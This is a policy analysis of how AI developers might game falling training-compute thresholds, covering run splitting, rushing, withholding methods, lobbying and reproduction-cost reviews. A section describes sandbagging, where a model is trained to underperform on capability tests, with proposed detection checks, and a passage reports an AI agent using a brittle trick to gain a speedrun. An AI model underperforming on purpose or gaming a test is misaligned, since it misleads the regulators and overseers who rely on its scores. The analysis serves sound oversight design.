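American banks have dealt with splitting since the 1970s. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it must count several transactions in one day as one if it knows they are by or for the same person. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source.

Courts have struggled with how much intent to require. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later the same year. An AI regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by automatically adding up the compute of related runs, whatever the developer's reasons for separating them. Intent would then affect only the penalty.

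The banking limit also suggests what could happen as a compute threshold falls. It stayed at $10,000 for more than fifty years while prices rose more than sevenfold, so it fell by over 85% in real terms. Banks came to file about 20 million reports a year, most of them on ordinary customers. In 2017 a Treasury inspector general criticised the tax authorities for seizing money from small businesses in structuring cases, and found that most of the businesses in its sample had earned the money legally. A compute threshold that falls threefold a year would drop by about 89% in two years, and many of the newly covered developers would have innocent reasons for running projects in several parts.

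Training runs last for months, so a one-day window for adding up compute would be useless. A compute rule could count all the compute that contributed to a model, however long the training took, and combine the contributions of companies that trained it together. It should not add up a company's compute across unrelated models. A developer that trains nine unrelated models of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP each has not built one model of about 10^26 FLOP, and a rule that treated the two as equivalent would cover firms just for training many smaller models.

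### Checking the reported total

Regulators currently depend on what developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to verify training compute or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. Counters built into chips might eventually help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

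Cloud companies' records are available sooner and already allow a rough check on total compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that providers could probably also use these records to tell large-scale training from inference without seeing the customer's code. Heim and colleagues also want the rules to cover developers that own their data centres, so that a company can't avoid them by classing its use as internal.

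If a developer uses several compute providers, each provider's records show only part of the developer's compute use. The regulator, or a body it trusts, would have to combine the records, and would need a common way to identify customers and their owners. It would also have to protect information that competitors would like to see.

A flag from an automatic classifier is a reason to ask for a job's records, but it is poor evidence of a violation. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but that nobody has systematically tested them against deliberate disguise. Even at 95% accuracy, most flags can be wrong when the training runs that matter are rare. Suppose there are 100 such runs among 10,000 large jobs, and the classifier is right about 95% of them and 95% of the other jobs. It would flag 95 of the 100 runs and 495 other jobs,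 so only about one flag in six would be correct.

Auditors inside the company can check more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole organisation, not just individual models, and should see information such as how the company allocates its compute. An auditor could then compare the company's total chip time with the time assigned to each model, to research and to customers. If research rose from 30% of the total to 50% in the quarter after a threshold cut, the company might have run more experiments rather than relabelled a training run, and the auditor could ask to see those experiments.

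## Influencing a reproduction-cost estimate

A reproduction-cost threshold depends only on the least training compute anyone needs to match a reference model, so the regulator can avoid most of the statistical disputes that arise with an index. But one new result can move the threshold, and developers can influence every stage of the review that sets it.

### One review from start to finish

The regulator first chooses the reference model. A developer that wants a high threshold will argue for a stronger model, or for one with skills that are expensive to reproduce, such as fluency in dozens of languages. A market leader that wants the rule to cover its smaller rivals will argue for a weaker one. The regulator also needs its own permanent copy of the model, because a developer that offers access only through its service could change or withdraw the model between reviews.

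The regulator then chooses the tests and decides what score counts as a match. Broader tests and a higher pass mark raise the compute a team needs, and so raise the threshold. The rules also have to specify what help the team may use. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model distilled from a larger one, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If teams could train on the reference model's outputs without counting the compute used to train that model, the estimate could fall about thirtyfold. As with an index, the estimate should treat distillation the same way the rule's compute count does.

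Next, one or more teams train models as cheaply as they can. Developers affect the result through which methods they publish, which researchers they hire and, if they take part, how hard they try. A developer that wants a lower threshold can give the teams a good method, while one that wants a higher threshold can withhold its methods for the same reason that firms hide their productivity under the ratchet effect.

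Finally, the regulator takes the lowest compute among the successful runs and multiplies it by the safety fraction. Suppose three teams use 1.5 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the first two match the reference. With a fraction of one half, the threshold is 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a slightly easier test had let the third team pass, the threshold would have been 4.5 × 10^24. A developer planning a model of 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a strong interest in a harder test, because its model would fall below the first threshold but above the second.

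### The falling cost of reproducing GPT-2

Nobody has carried out such a review, but programmers have done something similar with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Training the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips and cost about $43,000, according to Andrej Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026). In 2024, Karpathy reproduced it in 24 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The machine rented for $28 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*.

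In January 2026 Karpathy's newer project, nanochat, trained a model to match GPT-2 in 3.04 hours for about $73. A match required beating GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 benchmarks. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the project's record of its best runs, lists the training compute as 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP.

The compute for the earlier runs has to be estimated with the rule of thumb. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by Hans Gundlach, uses Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens for the original GPT-2 and gives just under 30 billion for the 2024 reproduction. The March 2026 estimates assume that nanochat's model stayed the same size as in January, so compute fell in proportion to the training data.

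| Date | Run | Time | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original | 168 hours | $43,000 | about 9 × 10^20 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's first reproduction | 24 hours | $672 | about 2.7 × 10^20 |
| 29 January 2026 | nanochat | 3.04 hours | $73 | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| 3 March 2026 | nanochat with a new dataset | 2.02 hours | about $48 | about 3.4 × 10^19 |
| 9 March 2026 | nanochat after automated tuning | 1.80 hours | about $43 | about 3.1 × 10^19 |

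From 2019 to January 2026, the cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell about 600-fold, but the compute needed fell only about 21-fold. Cost fell 2.5-fold a year, the rate Willison (2026) quotes from Karpathy, and compute fell about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the saving came from cheaper and better-used hardware. A regulator that mistook the fall in cost for a fall in compute would set the threshold nearly 30 times too low. The compute figure is rough, because *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives an estimate for the original GPT-2 that could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

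Rental prices are another source of error. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of another project's records, lists the cost of Karpathy's 2024 run as $576 (24 hours at $24 an hour) instead of $672.

Training time can also be a misleading measure of compute. Between 29 January and 9 March 2026, nanochat's training time fell by 41%, but its estimated compute fell by only a little over a quarter, partly because the project switched to less precise arithmetic, which lets the chips do more operations per second without reducing the number of operations. A developer that wants a low threshold could therefore cite time or cost records, while one that wants a high threshold would ask for a strict count of operations, which is the right measure for a rule written in FLOP.

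### Sudden drops and who sees them coming

The other project, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible on eight H100s. The model has to reach a prediction error of 3.28 on a set of web text. In May 2024, a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, took 45 minutes to reach that level. By late January 2025, contestants had cut the time to 2.93 minutes and the training data from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. By the rule of thumb, the compute fell 14-fold in eight months, from 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP to 5.4 × 10^17.

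Progress then slowed. By March 2026 the best run took 1.43 minutes, only about twice as fast as the January 2025 record. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records up to that point. It found that most of the first 20 applied or adapted techniques from existing research, whereas a third of the later ones introduced new ideas.

The first reviews under a reproduction-cost threshold would probably follow the same pattern. If the regulator started from an ordinary training method, its teams would quickly adopt known improvements, and the threshold would fall sharply even without new inventions. A developer that already used those improvements could predict much of the fall. The regulator could avoid this by letting the teams optimise for some months before it set the first threshold.

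A single discovery can also cause a sudden drop. On 19 November 2024 one contestant adopted a new software library, FlexAttention, and cut the speedrun record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. In March 2026 nanochat switched to an Nvidia dataset called ClimbMix, and its time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a user reported that ClimbMix worked. The dataset was already public, so the valuable information was that it worked.

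A developer that discovers how to reproduce a model with less compute can estimate the next threshold before anyone else. Suppose the best known reproduction takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is half of that, 10^25. The developer finds a dataset that cuts the compute by 27%, which would lower the threshold to 7.3 × 10^24. It can train its own model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP before publishing the discovery. Once the threshold falls, a rival's new model trained with the same amount of compute would be covered. The developer's estimate could be wrong, because another team may find a larger reduction or the regulator may reject the result.

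The regulator could announce each cut several months before it took effect. This would give rivals the same information as the discoverer, but it would also give every developer time to rush before the cut.

### When the public estimate is too high

A public team depends heavily on what other people publish. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup in the contest to ideas imported from papers and software, a threefold speedup to adapted ideas and a 1.6-fold speedup to the contestants' own inventions. These multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31-fold. Contestants might have invented some of the imported techniques themselves, but a team cut off from recent research would probably still find a much higher minimum.

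AI agents have the same weakness. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the speedrun, found that they were very good at tuning settings and combining methods but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

If developers keep their best techniques private, the public team will overestimate the minimum compute needed to match the reference model, and the threshold will be too high. Suppose the public team needs 10^25 FLOP and the best developer needs a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10^24. A safety fraction of one half sets the threshold at 5 × 10^24, so that developer can train an uncovered model with up to twice the effective compute of the reference. To cover every model that matches the reference, the regulator would have to set the fraction at a quarter, but it couldn't know that without seeing the developer's private method.

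Differences in budget widen the gap. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. A team that can't afford large experiments may waste its one big run on a method that fails, or overlook a method that only helps at that size. But public teams sometimes lead. Speedrun contestants created Muon, an optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training) that the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used.

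### When it is too low

A team that tunes its method narrowly to the tests can underestimate the compute needed to reproduce the reference model's capabilities. Its model passes the tests with less compute but is less capable than the reference, so a threshold based on that estimate also covers models weaker than the reference.

In July 2026, METR (2026) gave AI agents up to $10,000 each to improve on a speedrun record. Among other tricks, one agent stopped training part of the model once it came within about 0.001 of the target error. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. He would have accepted about 60% of the speedup from the agent running Opus 4.8 and 50% of the speedup from the one running GPT-5.5. The validated gains were 1% to 1.5%, so the effect was small in this case.

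Choosing data to suit the tests could matter much more. Karpathy's 2024 copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, with about a tenth as many training tokens. Gundlach suggests that the newer data might be closer to what HellaSwag tests. He also says the comparison is unfair to the original, which probably went through the same text many times. Reviewers who relied on one such test to judge a reproduction could still mistake well-chosen data for a large general gain.

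Luck can also lower the estimate. Karpathy ran the same nanochat recipe seven times and got CORE scores from 0.251 to 0.268, and only four runs beat GPT-2. If a cheaper recipe passed 30% of the time, a team that tried it ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one pass. The speedrun's rules guard against this by requiring enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average result meets the target. Repeating a two-minute run is easy, but a regulator could hardly afford to repeat the training of a large reference model. It could instead use more test questions and train several smaller models to measure how much results vary between runs.

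Teams can also move work outside the official count. Speedrun contestants once used a software setting that saved about three seconds of training but required some 25 minutes of untimed preparation. The organisers banned the setting. A reproduction team could use a lot of compute to select data or generate examples before the run it reports. The regulator should count that work if the rule would count it for a commercial model.

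### Deliberate underperformance

A developer can also keep the threshold high by making its own model fail the tests for matching the reference. Suppose the best known reproduction takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which gives a threshold of 10^25, and a developer builds a model that could match the reference with 1.2 × 10^25. If the model passes the tests, the threshold falls to 6 × 10^24 and covers the developer's next model, at 9 × 10^24. If the developer trains the model to score slightly too low to pass, the threshold stays at 10^25 and the next model is not covered.

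If the reference model underperformed, the effect would be the opposite. Its low initial score would make it easier to match, so the threshold would fall too far. The regulator should therefore be suspicious of unexpectedly low scores from both.

Developers want customers to see their models at their best, which limits this tactic. It is more plausible for a model that a company keeps for internal use, or for skills that few customers pay for. A regulator could compare official results with public benchmarks and customers' experience, but only for released models.

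The AI Futures Project considered the same problem in its August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development. After an initial pause, the government could require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve outside customers, and another share, such as 25%, for safety research that they publish. It would measure how capable the leading models were and adjust the shares accordingly. Companies might then make their models underperform on tests of AI research skills to avoid stricter limits. The project's other options include letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and capping catastrophic risk as estimated by outside assessors.

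It suggests including private benchmarks in the measurements, since developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. This should work well against narrow tuning but less well against deliberate underperformance, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a whole subject, such as virology, without knowing the exact questions.

The regulator could also fine-tune the model on the kind of task in the test. If the model has a skill but has learned to hide it, a little training should bring it back. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills. In a reproduction review, the regulator would therefore need to give the reference model the same extra training and keep the amount small, perhaps below 1% of the original compute. Otherwise the regulator might count a model as a match only because of skills the extra training added.

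The third check is to have AI systems review all of a company's AI research for signs that it trained a model to underperform. This check doesn't depend on test scores because it looks for evidence of the training itself. It would require access to the company's records, and the AI reviewers might run on models that one of the regulated companies built. Human auditors could check a sample of the reviewers' work.

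The AI Futures Project thinks these methods would probably detect deliberate underperformance, but it reports no experiment and drew up all its proposals in about a week. It also designed them for a different rule, under which a company gains by making its most capable models look weak. Under a reproduction-cost threshold, a company gains by making an unusually efficient model fall just short of the reference. A small shortfall is easier to pass off as noise, so the regulator should also investigate near misses.

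### Competing teams and several reference models

If several teams estimate the cost, a developer can't keep the estimate high by influencing just one of them, because the regulator needs only one team to find a cheap method. The GPT-2 projects show how much a single team can miss. In October 2024, the speedrun's organisers applied their method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233. Willison reports in *nanochat* that when Karpathy launched nanochat a year later, it took 12 hours at about $24 an hour, or $288, to slightly outperform GPT-2. Many of nanochat's later improvements came from the speedrun.

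Having more teams doesn't necessarily provide many independent sources of ideas. METR found that ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. A developer could hire several of them for ordinary reasons and slow the public effort considerably. Contracts that kept key researchers on a regulator's team until a review ended would help. AI agents could serve as an additional team, and they are improving. Wang (2026) credits an AI system with cutting the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June.

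Using several reference models would reduce the influence of narrow tuning and lucky runs. Suppose teams match three reference models with a third, a quarter and a tenth of their original compute. The regulator could use the median, a quarter, and investigate the tenth before accepting such a large saving. Small reference models would take little compute to reproduce often, but they can't replace a large one. Gains in the speedrun were similar for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but both are tiny compared with the models that current thresholds cover.

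### Prizes and confidential disclosure

A regulator could also offer prizes for cheaper reproductions. METR estimated that each 1% improvement in the speedrun took about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about $170,000 in labour. The estimate relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses. It leaves out upstream research, so the true cost is probably higher. Prizes of this size might still be enough for small models, since the speedrun has attracted dozens of contributors who compete mainly for recognition.

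Prizes would do less to persuade a large developer to reveal a method. If a higher threshold or an advantage over rivals were worth €10 million to it, a €1 million prize would not persuade it to do so. Prizes are mainly useful for helping outsiders find the same method independently.

Paying a fixed sum for the best result at each review rewards contestants for hiding progress until the last day. Paying for each percentage reduction as it arrives removes that reason to wait, provided the rate doesn't rise over time. The regulator should pay only after another team has repeated the result.

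Prizes have a more serious drawback for a safety rule, because they pay people to make powerful models cheaper to build. If the regulator published the winning methods, it would help the developers it was trying to keep below the threshold. It could accept entries in confidence and publish only the compute figure, but other researchers could not then check the result.

The law could deal more directly with private techniques by requiring each large developer to confidentially give the regulator its most efficient training method, along with records of the compute used and the test scores. The public team would then start from the best private method instead of the best published one. Developers would worry about leaks, especially if team members later joined competitors. The regulator could instead have the developer carry out the reproduction while auditors supervise.

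A developer in that position has little reason to try hard to reduce the compute its reproduction uses. The regulator could compare the reproduction with the models the developer released over the following year. If the developer claimed to need 2 × 10^25 FLOP to match the reference, then soon released an equally capable model that took 8 × 10^24, it would have to show that it had discovered the improvement after the review.

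### Who would pay

The cost of the final training run limits how large the reference model can be. The January 2026 nanochat run performed about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. At that rate, a reproduction would cost about $1.7 million at 10^24 FLOP, $17 million at 10^25 and $170 million at 10^26. These figures cover only one successful run. Speedrun contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A large run that just misses the pass mark also costs as much as one that succeeds.

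Matching an older reference model costs less. With threefold annual progress, matching a two-year-old model that took 10^26 FLOP would cost about $19 million per attempt, which a government programme could afford but most universities could not. If the regulator can't afford any attempt at a suitable reference model, it has to rely on models that commercial developers have already trained, and their incentives then affect the estimate most.

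Taxpayers could fund the work, or covered developers could pay for it through a levy set several years in advance, as with new benchmarks. Donated chips or computing time would be riskier because a donor could withdraw them just before the final run.

Developers that want a high threshold can also lobby for less public spending on the team that makes the estimate, because a team with less money tries fewer methods and finds a higher minimum. The law could counter this by reducing the safety fraction, for example from one half to one third, in any year when the team's budget does not cover at least three full attempts. Developers would then have a reason to want the team properly funded.

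## How exposed each design is to each tactic

Each of the three designs is badly exposed to a different tactic. Developers can time their runs around a fixed schedule, lobby over the measurements behind an index, and withhold the methods a reproduction team needs. Splitting and relabelling are about equally effective against all three.

The ratings assume that the threshold can fall once a year (or at any time under a reproduction-cost threshold), that models finished before a cut stay exempt, and that being covered is burdensome enough for developers to want to avoid it. If the threshold only triggers paperwork, large developers have little reason to use any of the tactics, and every rating drops. "High" means one developer, or a few with the same interest, could plausibly double the effective compute of the largest uncovered run. "Medium" means the gain would be smaller, or would depend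 on information or help the developer may not have. "Low" means the tactic would make little difference.

| Tactic | Fixed schedule | Re-estimated index | Reproduction-cost threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | High | Medium | Low | Truck and tax studies for the schedule, mostly reasoning for the others |
| Withholding | Low | Medium | High | Reasoning, supported by ratchet effects in other settings |
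| Lobbying over inputs | Low once enacted | High | Medium | Spread of published estimates and past cases for the index, reasoning for the others |
| Splitting or relabelling | Medium | Medium | Medium | Chip export rules and bank reporting, with reasoning for the comparison |

None of the ratings rests on how AI developers have responded to a falling threshold, because no developer has yet faced one.

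### Rushing

If the threshold halves every year, a run that finishes just before a cut can use twice as much compute as one that finishes just after, and developers know the dates years ahead. The evidence for a high rating is the strongest in the table, but it comes from other fields, mainly the rushes before the 2007 truck standard and the 1993 tax rise. It is also mixed, because other standards and tax reforms caused little or no rush, and OpenAI released GPT-5 just after an EU deadline.

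An index can offer a larger gain than the halving schedule, because a reading of threefold progress cuts the threshold by a factor of three. The rating is only medium because developers learn the size of the cut at the review and can't arrange chips and staff around it years in advance. They would probably still move a run due in early January, but might not move one due in mid-June. If true progress is threefold, moving the June run to December is worthwhile if the regulator measures a factor of 3 but not if it measures 1.5. Truck purchases are weak evidence that this uncertainty discourages such moves, since early buying before the 2027 standard reportedly faded while the EPA was still revising the rule.

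Under a reproduction-cost threshold, most developers can't plan to train just before a cut because they don't know when it will come. A developer that has found a cheaper training method is an exception, since it can train first and publish the method afterwards. If the regulator announces each cut several months ahead, every developer knows the date, and the exposure rating rises to medium.

### Withholding

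A fixed schedule doesn't depend on measured progress, so hiding an efficiency gain can't change the threshold. At most, it could make legislators think the schedule needs no revision.

An index is moderately exposed. One developer among many can shift an average only slightly, and a regulator with compute records and access to the models can detect an efficiency gain that the developer is using. The index would be highly exposed if it followed the single most efficient method the regulator knew of, or if several developers held back together.

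A reproduction team can copy only the methods it knows about, so a large private lead could leave the threshold twice as high as it should be, even with a safety fraction of one half. This could happen without any developer withholding methods to game the threshold, because the largest developers already keep most of their methods private for commercial reasons.

People in Soviet factories and in experiments hid their ability when revealing it would have made their targets harder, a pattern called the ratchet effect. This evidence doesn't show how much an AI developer would hide, so these ratings rest mainly on reasoning.

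### Lobbying over inputs

Reasonable methods applied to the same data gave one-year thresholds that differed sevenfold. With an index, developers can argue over that range at every review. Past cases such as the repeated relaxation of American limits on computer exports and the false submissions to LIBOR support the high rating.

A reproduction-cost threshold involves fewer statistical choices. If a developer claims that nobody can match the reference model with 10^25 FLOP, a team can disprove the claim by doing it. The remaining choices still matter a lot, because allowing uncounted help from a larger model could lower the estimate about thirtyfold. But the regulator can make most of these choices once, before anyone knows the results, so the rating is medium.

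Heim and Koessler's first-pass ranking of possible regulatory metrics gives some support for the order of these ratings. They judge training compute very difficult to circumvent, effective compute moderately difficult, and capability tests somewhat easier than either. A fixed schedule uses only training compute. An index adds effective compute at each review, and a reproduction-cost threshold adds capability tests. The ranking is their judgement, not an experimental result, and it concerns metrics applied to individual models. To change an index, a developer has to influence a whole review, which is harder than making a model underperform on a test.

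The low rating for a fixed schedule holds only if the legislature leaves the law unchanged, and more firms will want it amended as the threshold falls. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 above 10^25. A schedule that had reached 10^25 by then could cover about twice as many models as an unchanged threshold of 10^26, depending on how many were exempt because of their age. The developers of the extra models would have a shared reason to lobby for amending the law.

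Developers could also argue that a falling threshold should rise instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. A firm that has just come under a falling threshold could argue in good faith that this is the better policy.

But a schedule that nobody could reopen would be worse. Brundage and colleagues note that simple measures such as compute are more predictable for companies than measures that track risk more closely, but they want any threshold that triggers audits to be changeable. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly. So the legislature has to leave a way to correct the schedule without giving developers a new chance to game it every year.

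### Splitting and relabelling

A developer that leaves synthetic data out of its compute total, or trains two halves of a model in separate companies, gains as much under one design as another. The gain depends on what the rule counts, whether it adds up related runs, and whether anyone checks. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit export limits that were not on a falling schedule, and bank customers split deposits to stay under a reporting limit that didn't change for decades.

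Ansari points to gaps that no way of updating the threshold would close. Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute. They can also fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the pre-training compute. Lowering the threshold does not cover the extra compute used in answering, and covers fine-tuning only if the rule also counts the original model's compute.

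Independent checks affect exposure more than the choice of design does. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. They point to widespread "null compliance", in which a regulator cannot tell whether a company ignored the rule or was not covered by it. The medium rating for all three designs is therefore an average. Exposure is high if developers calculate and report their own totals under a narrow definition, and low if auditors check totals calculated under a broad one.

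A fixed schedule gives a developer more time to plan a split, while a sudden cut under a reproduction-cost threshold could catch a run that the developer has already designed as a single whole. These differences are too small to justify choosing one design over another.

### Three years from 10^26 FLOP

The fixed schedule looks safest from deliberate gaming, which is all the ratings cover, because it has two low ratings and the others have at most one. A schedule can also fail without gaming if the legislature misjudges the rate of progress.

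Suppose every design starts at 10^26 FLOP and the regulator lowers the threshold once a year. The table shows where each design stands just after the third cut, if true progress is a factor of 3 or a factor of 10 a year. In the third row, developers have persuaded the regulator to measure only two thirds of the true annual factor (2 instead of 3, or 6.7 instead of 10). In the last row, the regulator uses no safety fraction, and its reproduction team is always six months behind the best developer.

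| Design | Threshold, progress of 3 (FLOP) | Effective compute at that threshold | Threshold, progress of 10 (FLOP) | Effective compute at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, halving yearly | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Accurate index | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Index that reads two thirds of the truth | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
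| Reproduction team six months behind | 6.4 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

With threefold progress, the schedule and the gamed index give the same threshold, because the gamed index is 2 every year and so halves the threshold annually, as the schedule does. Under either design, the effective compute of the largest uncovered run grows 3.4-fold in three years. With tenfold progress, it grows 125-fold under the schedule but still 3.4-fold under the gamed index.

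The general formula is

growth in uncovered effective compute = (g / c)^n

where g is true progress per year, c is the factor by which the threshold falls each year, and n is the number of years. Under a fixed schedule, the legislature chooses c in advance. Under an index, c is whatever the regulator measures. When both are too low, the design with the lower c does more harm. To match the damage that the halving schedule does at tenfold progress, developers would have to persuade the regulator to read 2 when the truth was 10, three years in a row. That would be hard to do to a regulator that could test the new models.

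The reproduction team's error doesn't accumulate if its lag stays constant. At threefold annual progress, a six-month lag makes the threshold 1.7 times too high after both one year and three. A safety fraction of one half would more than offset this, and would reduce the excess at tenfold progress from 3.2 times to 1.6. But a constant lag is a generous assumption, because if developers published less each year, the team would fall further behind and its error would grow.

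The schedule is more accurate if the legislature guesses the rate of progress better. If it divided the threshold by 3 each year and progress really was threefold, the schedule would be exactly right and more accurate than the gamed index. If progress was tenfold, the threshold would be 37 times too high after three years. If progress was 1.5-fold, it would be eight times too low and would cover models with an eighth of the intended effective compute. A schedule is at least as accurate as this gamed index if its annual factor is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate of progress.

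That standard is hard to meet. Anson Ho's best guess is 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a schedule based on 10 has only about a one in four chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate.

An index would not necessarily do better three times out of four, because much of Ho's uncertainty is about how fast progress has already been. An unmanipulated index built on the same public data could be just as wrong as the schedule. An index has a clear advantage only if the regulator's own tests and access to compute records reduce the error well below what outsiders can achieve. Without such access, it has most of the schedule's error and is also exposed to lobbying.

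A threshold can reasonably fall more slowly than algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, since society may get better at managing models of a given capability. Growth of 3.4-fold over three years might therefore be acceptable, but society seems much less likely to adapt to a 125-fold increase in the same time.

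The interval between threshold cuts can also matter more than gaming. If progress is tenfold a year, even a perfect annual index lets the largest uncovered run reach ten times the intended effective compute by the day before the next cut. Quarterly reviews would reduce that to 1.8 times. If a regulator sees progress accelerating and can get the data in time, it may therefore gain more from frequent reviews than from another safeguard against lobbying.

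At tenfold progress, keeping the threshold accurate would require the regulator to supervise a very large number of small developers. The threshold would fall to 10^23 FLOP in three years, and about 53 Nvidia A100 chips running at peak speed could perform that much computation in ten weeks. *The Closing Window* warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and it suggests restricting research as well. None of the three designs solves this problem, though the halving schedule delays it by leaving the more capable models uncovered.

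### How much notice developers need

Developers have good reasons to want to know a threshold in advance. Bommasani and colleagues point out that developers can prepare better if they know early that a rule will cover them, and that some duties make sense only if they do. For example, a developer that learns only after release that its model is covered can't change how it handled the training data.

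Developers most need to know the threshold for the next year or two. Training alone may take nine months, and before that they have to choose the model's size and prepare the data. Knowing the exact threshold five years ahead would help them plan data centres, but they can build those without knowing how large each run will be. A rule can therefore fix the threshold for the near future and leave later values open.

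Even a short guarantee risks leaving the threshold too high, because algorithms keep improving while it lasts. The regulator can allow for the progress it expects, but if it expects algorithms to become 3 times more efficient and they become 10 times more efficient, a threshold set a year ahead will be 3.3 times too high.

The length of the notice period matters less under a rule that imposes duties than under a ban. A developer whose forecast was wrong can still train the model and comply with the duties, but under a ban it would have to abandon or shrink the run. Developers therefore need notice most under a ban, which is also where a threshold that is too high does the most harm.

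### A fixed schedule with a bounded correction

A legislature could list a threshold for every year and let the regulator make each cut up to 1.5 times larger or smaller. If the schedule halved the threshold every year, the actual cut each year would be by a factor of 1.33 to 3. Heim and Koessler recommend something similar in principle, saying that regulators should be able to update even a threshold that moves automatically as they learn more about which models are risky.

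The next table compares this with the simpler designs. The ranges show what a developer would know at the start if it were confident that progress would be between 2 and 10 a year. The last column assumes that the regulator measures progress accurately and uses its full powers of correction.

| Design | Possible thresholds after one year (FLOP) | Possible thresholds after three years (FLOP) | Effective compute after three years, progress of 10 |
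|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, halving yearly | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^28 |
| Halving with correction in either direction | 3.3 × 10^25 to 7.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 4.2 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Halving with correction downwards only | 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| Accurate index | 1.0 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^23 to 1.25 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

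The correction works well when the schedule is slightly wrong. At threefold progress, the regulator would use its full power every year and hold effective compute constant. A developer planning a run for the following year would know the threshold to within a factor of about 2, compared with 5 under the index. At tenfold progress, the correction is too small. It cuts the growth in uncovered effective compute from 125-fold to 37-fold, still far more than a moderately gamed index would allow.

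Letting the regulator correct the schedule in both directions can also make it worse. If progress were threefold a year but developers persuaded the regulator to make the smallest cut every year, uncovered effective compute would grow about 11-fold in three years, compared with 3.4-fold if the regulator left the schedule alone.

A correction that can only lower the threshold avoids this, because lobbyists can at most preserve the original schedule. The regulator couldn't fix a schedule that fell too fast, which would burden small developers, but the covered firms could ask the legislature to change the law and would have a strong interest in doing so. Few organisations have a comparable interest in asking for a faster cut, so it makes sense to use an automatic procedure for faster cuts.

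This mixed design is as exposed to rushing as an ordinary schedule, and slightly more exposed when the correction makes a cut larger. Monthly steps would again remove most of the incentive to rush, if the regulator announced any correction before the year began. Withholding and lobbying could still affect the correction, but only within its limits.

### An index checked by reproduction

A regulator could instead run an index every year and test it every three years by having a team match the reference model. In the example where the index gives 2 and the true figure is 3, the threshold would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years, or 3.4 times its correct level. A team six months behind the best developer would match the reference model with 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator lowered the threshold to that figure, it would be 1.7 times the correct level.

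A successful reproduction shows that 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP is enough, but another team might know a method that needs less. A failed attempt is even weaker evidence. The regulator should therefore use the result only to lower the threshold, and keep the index figure when the team needs more compute than the index implies.

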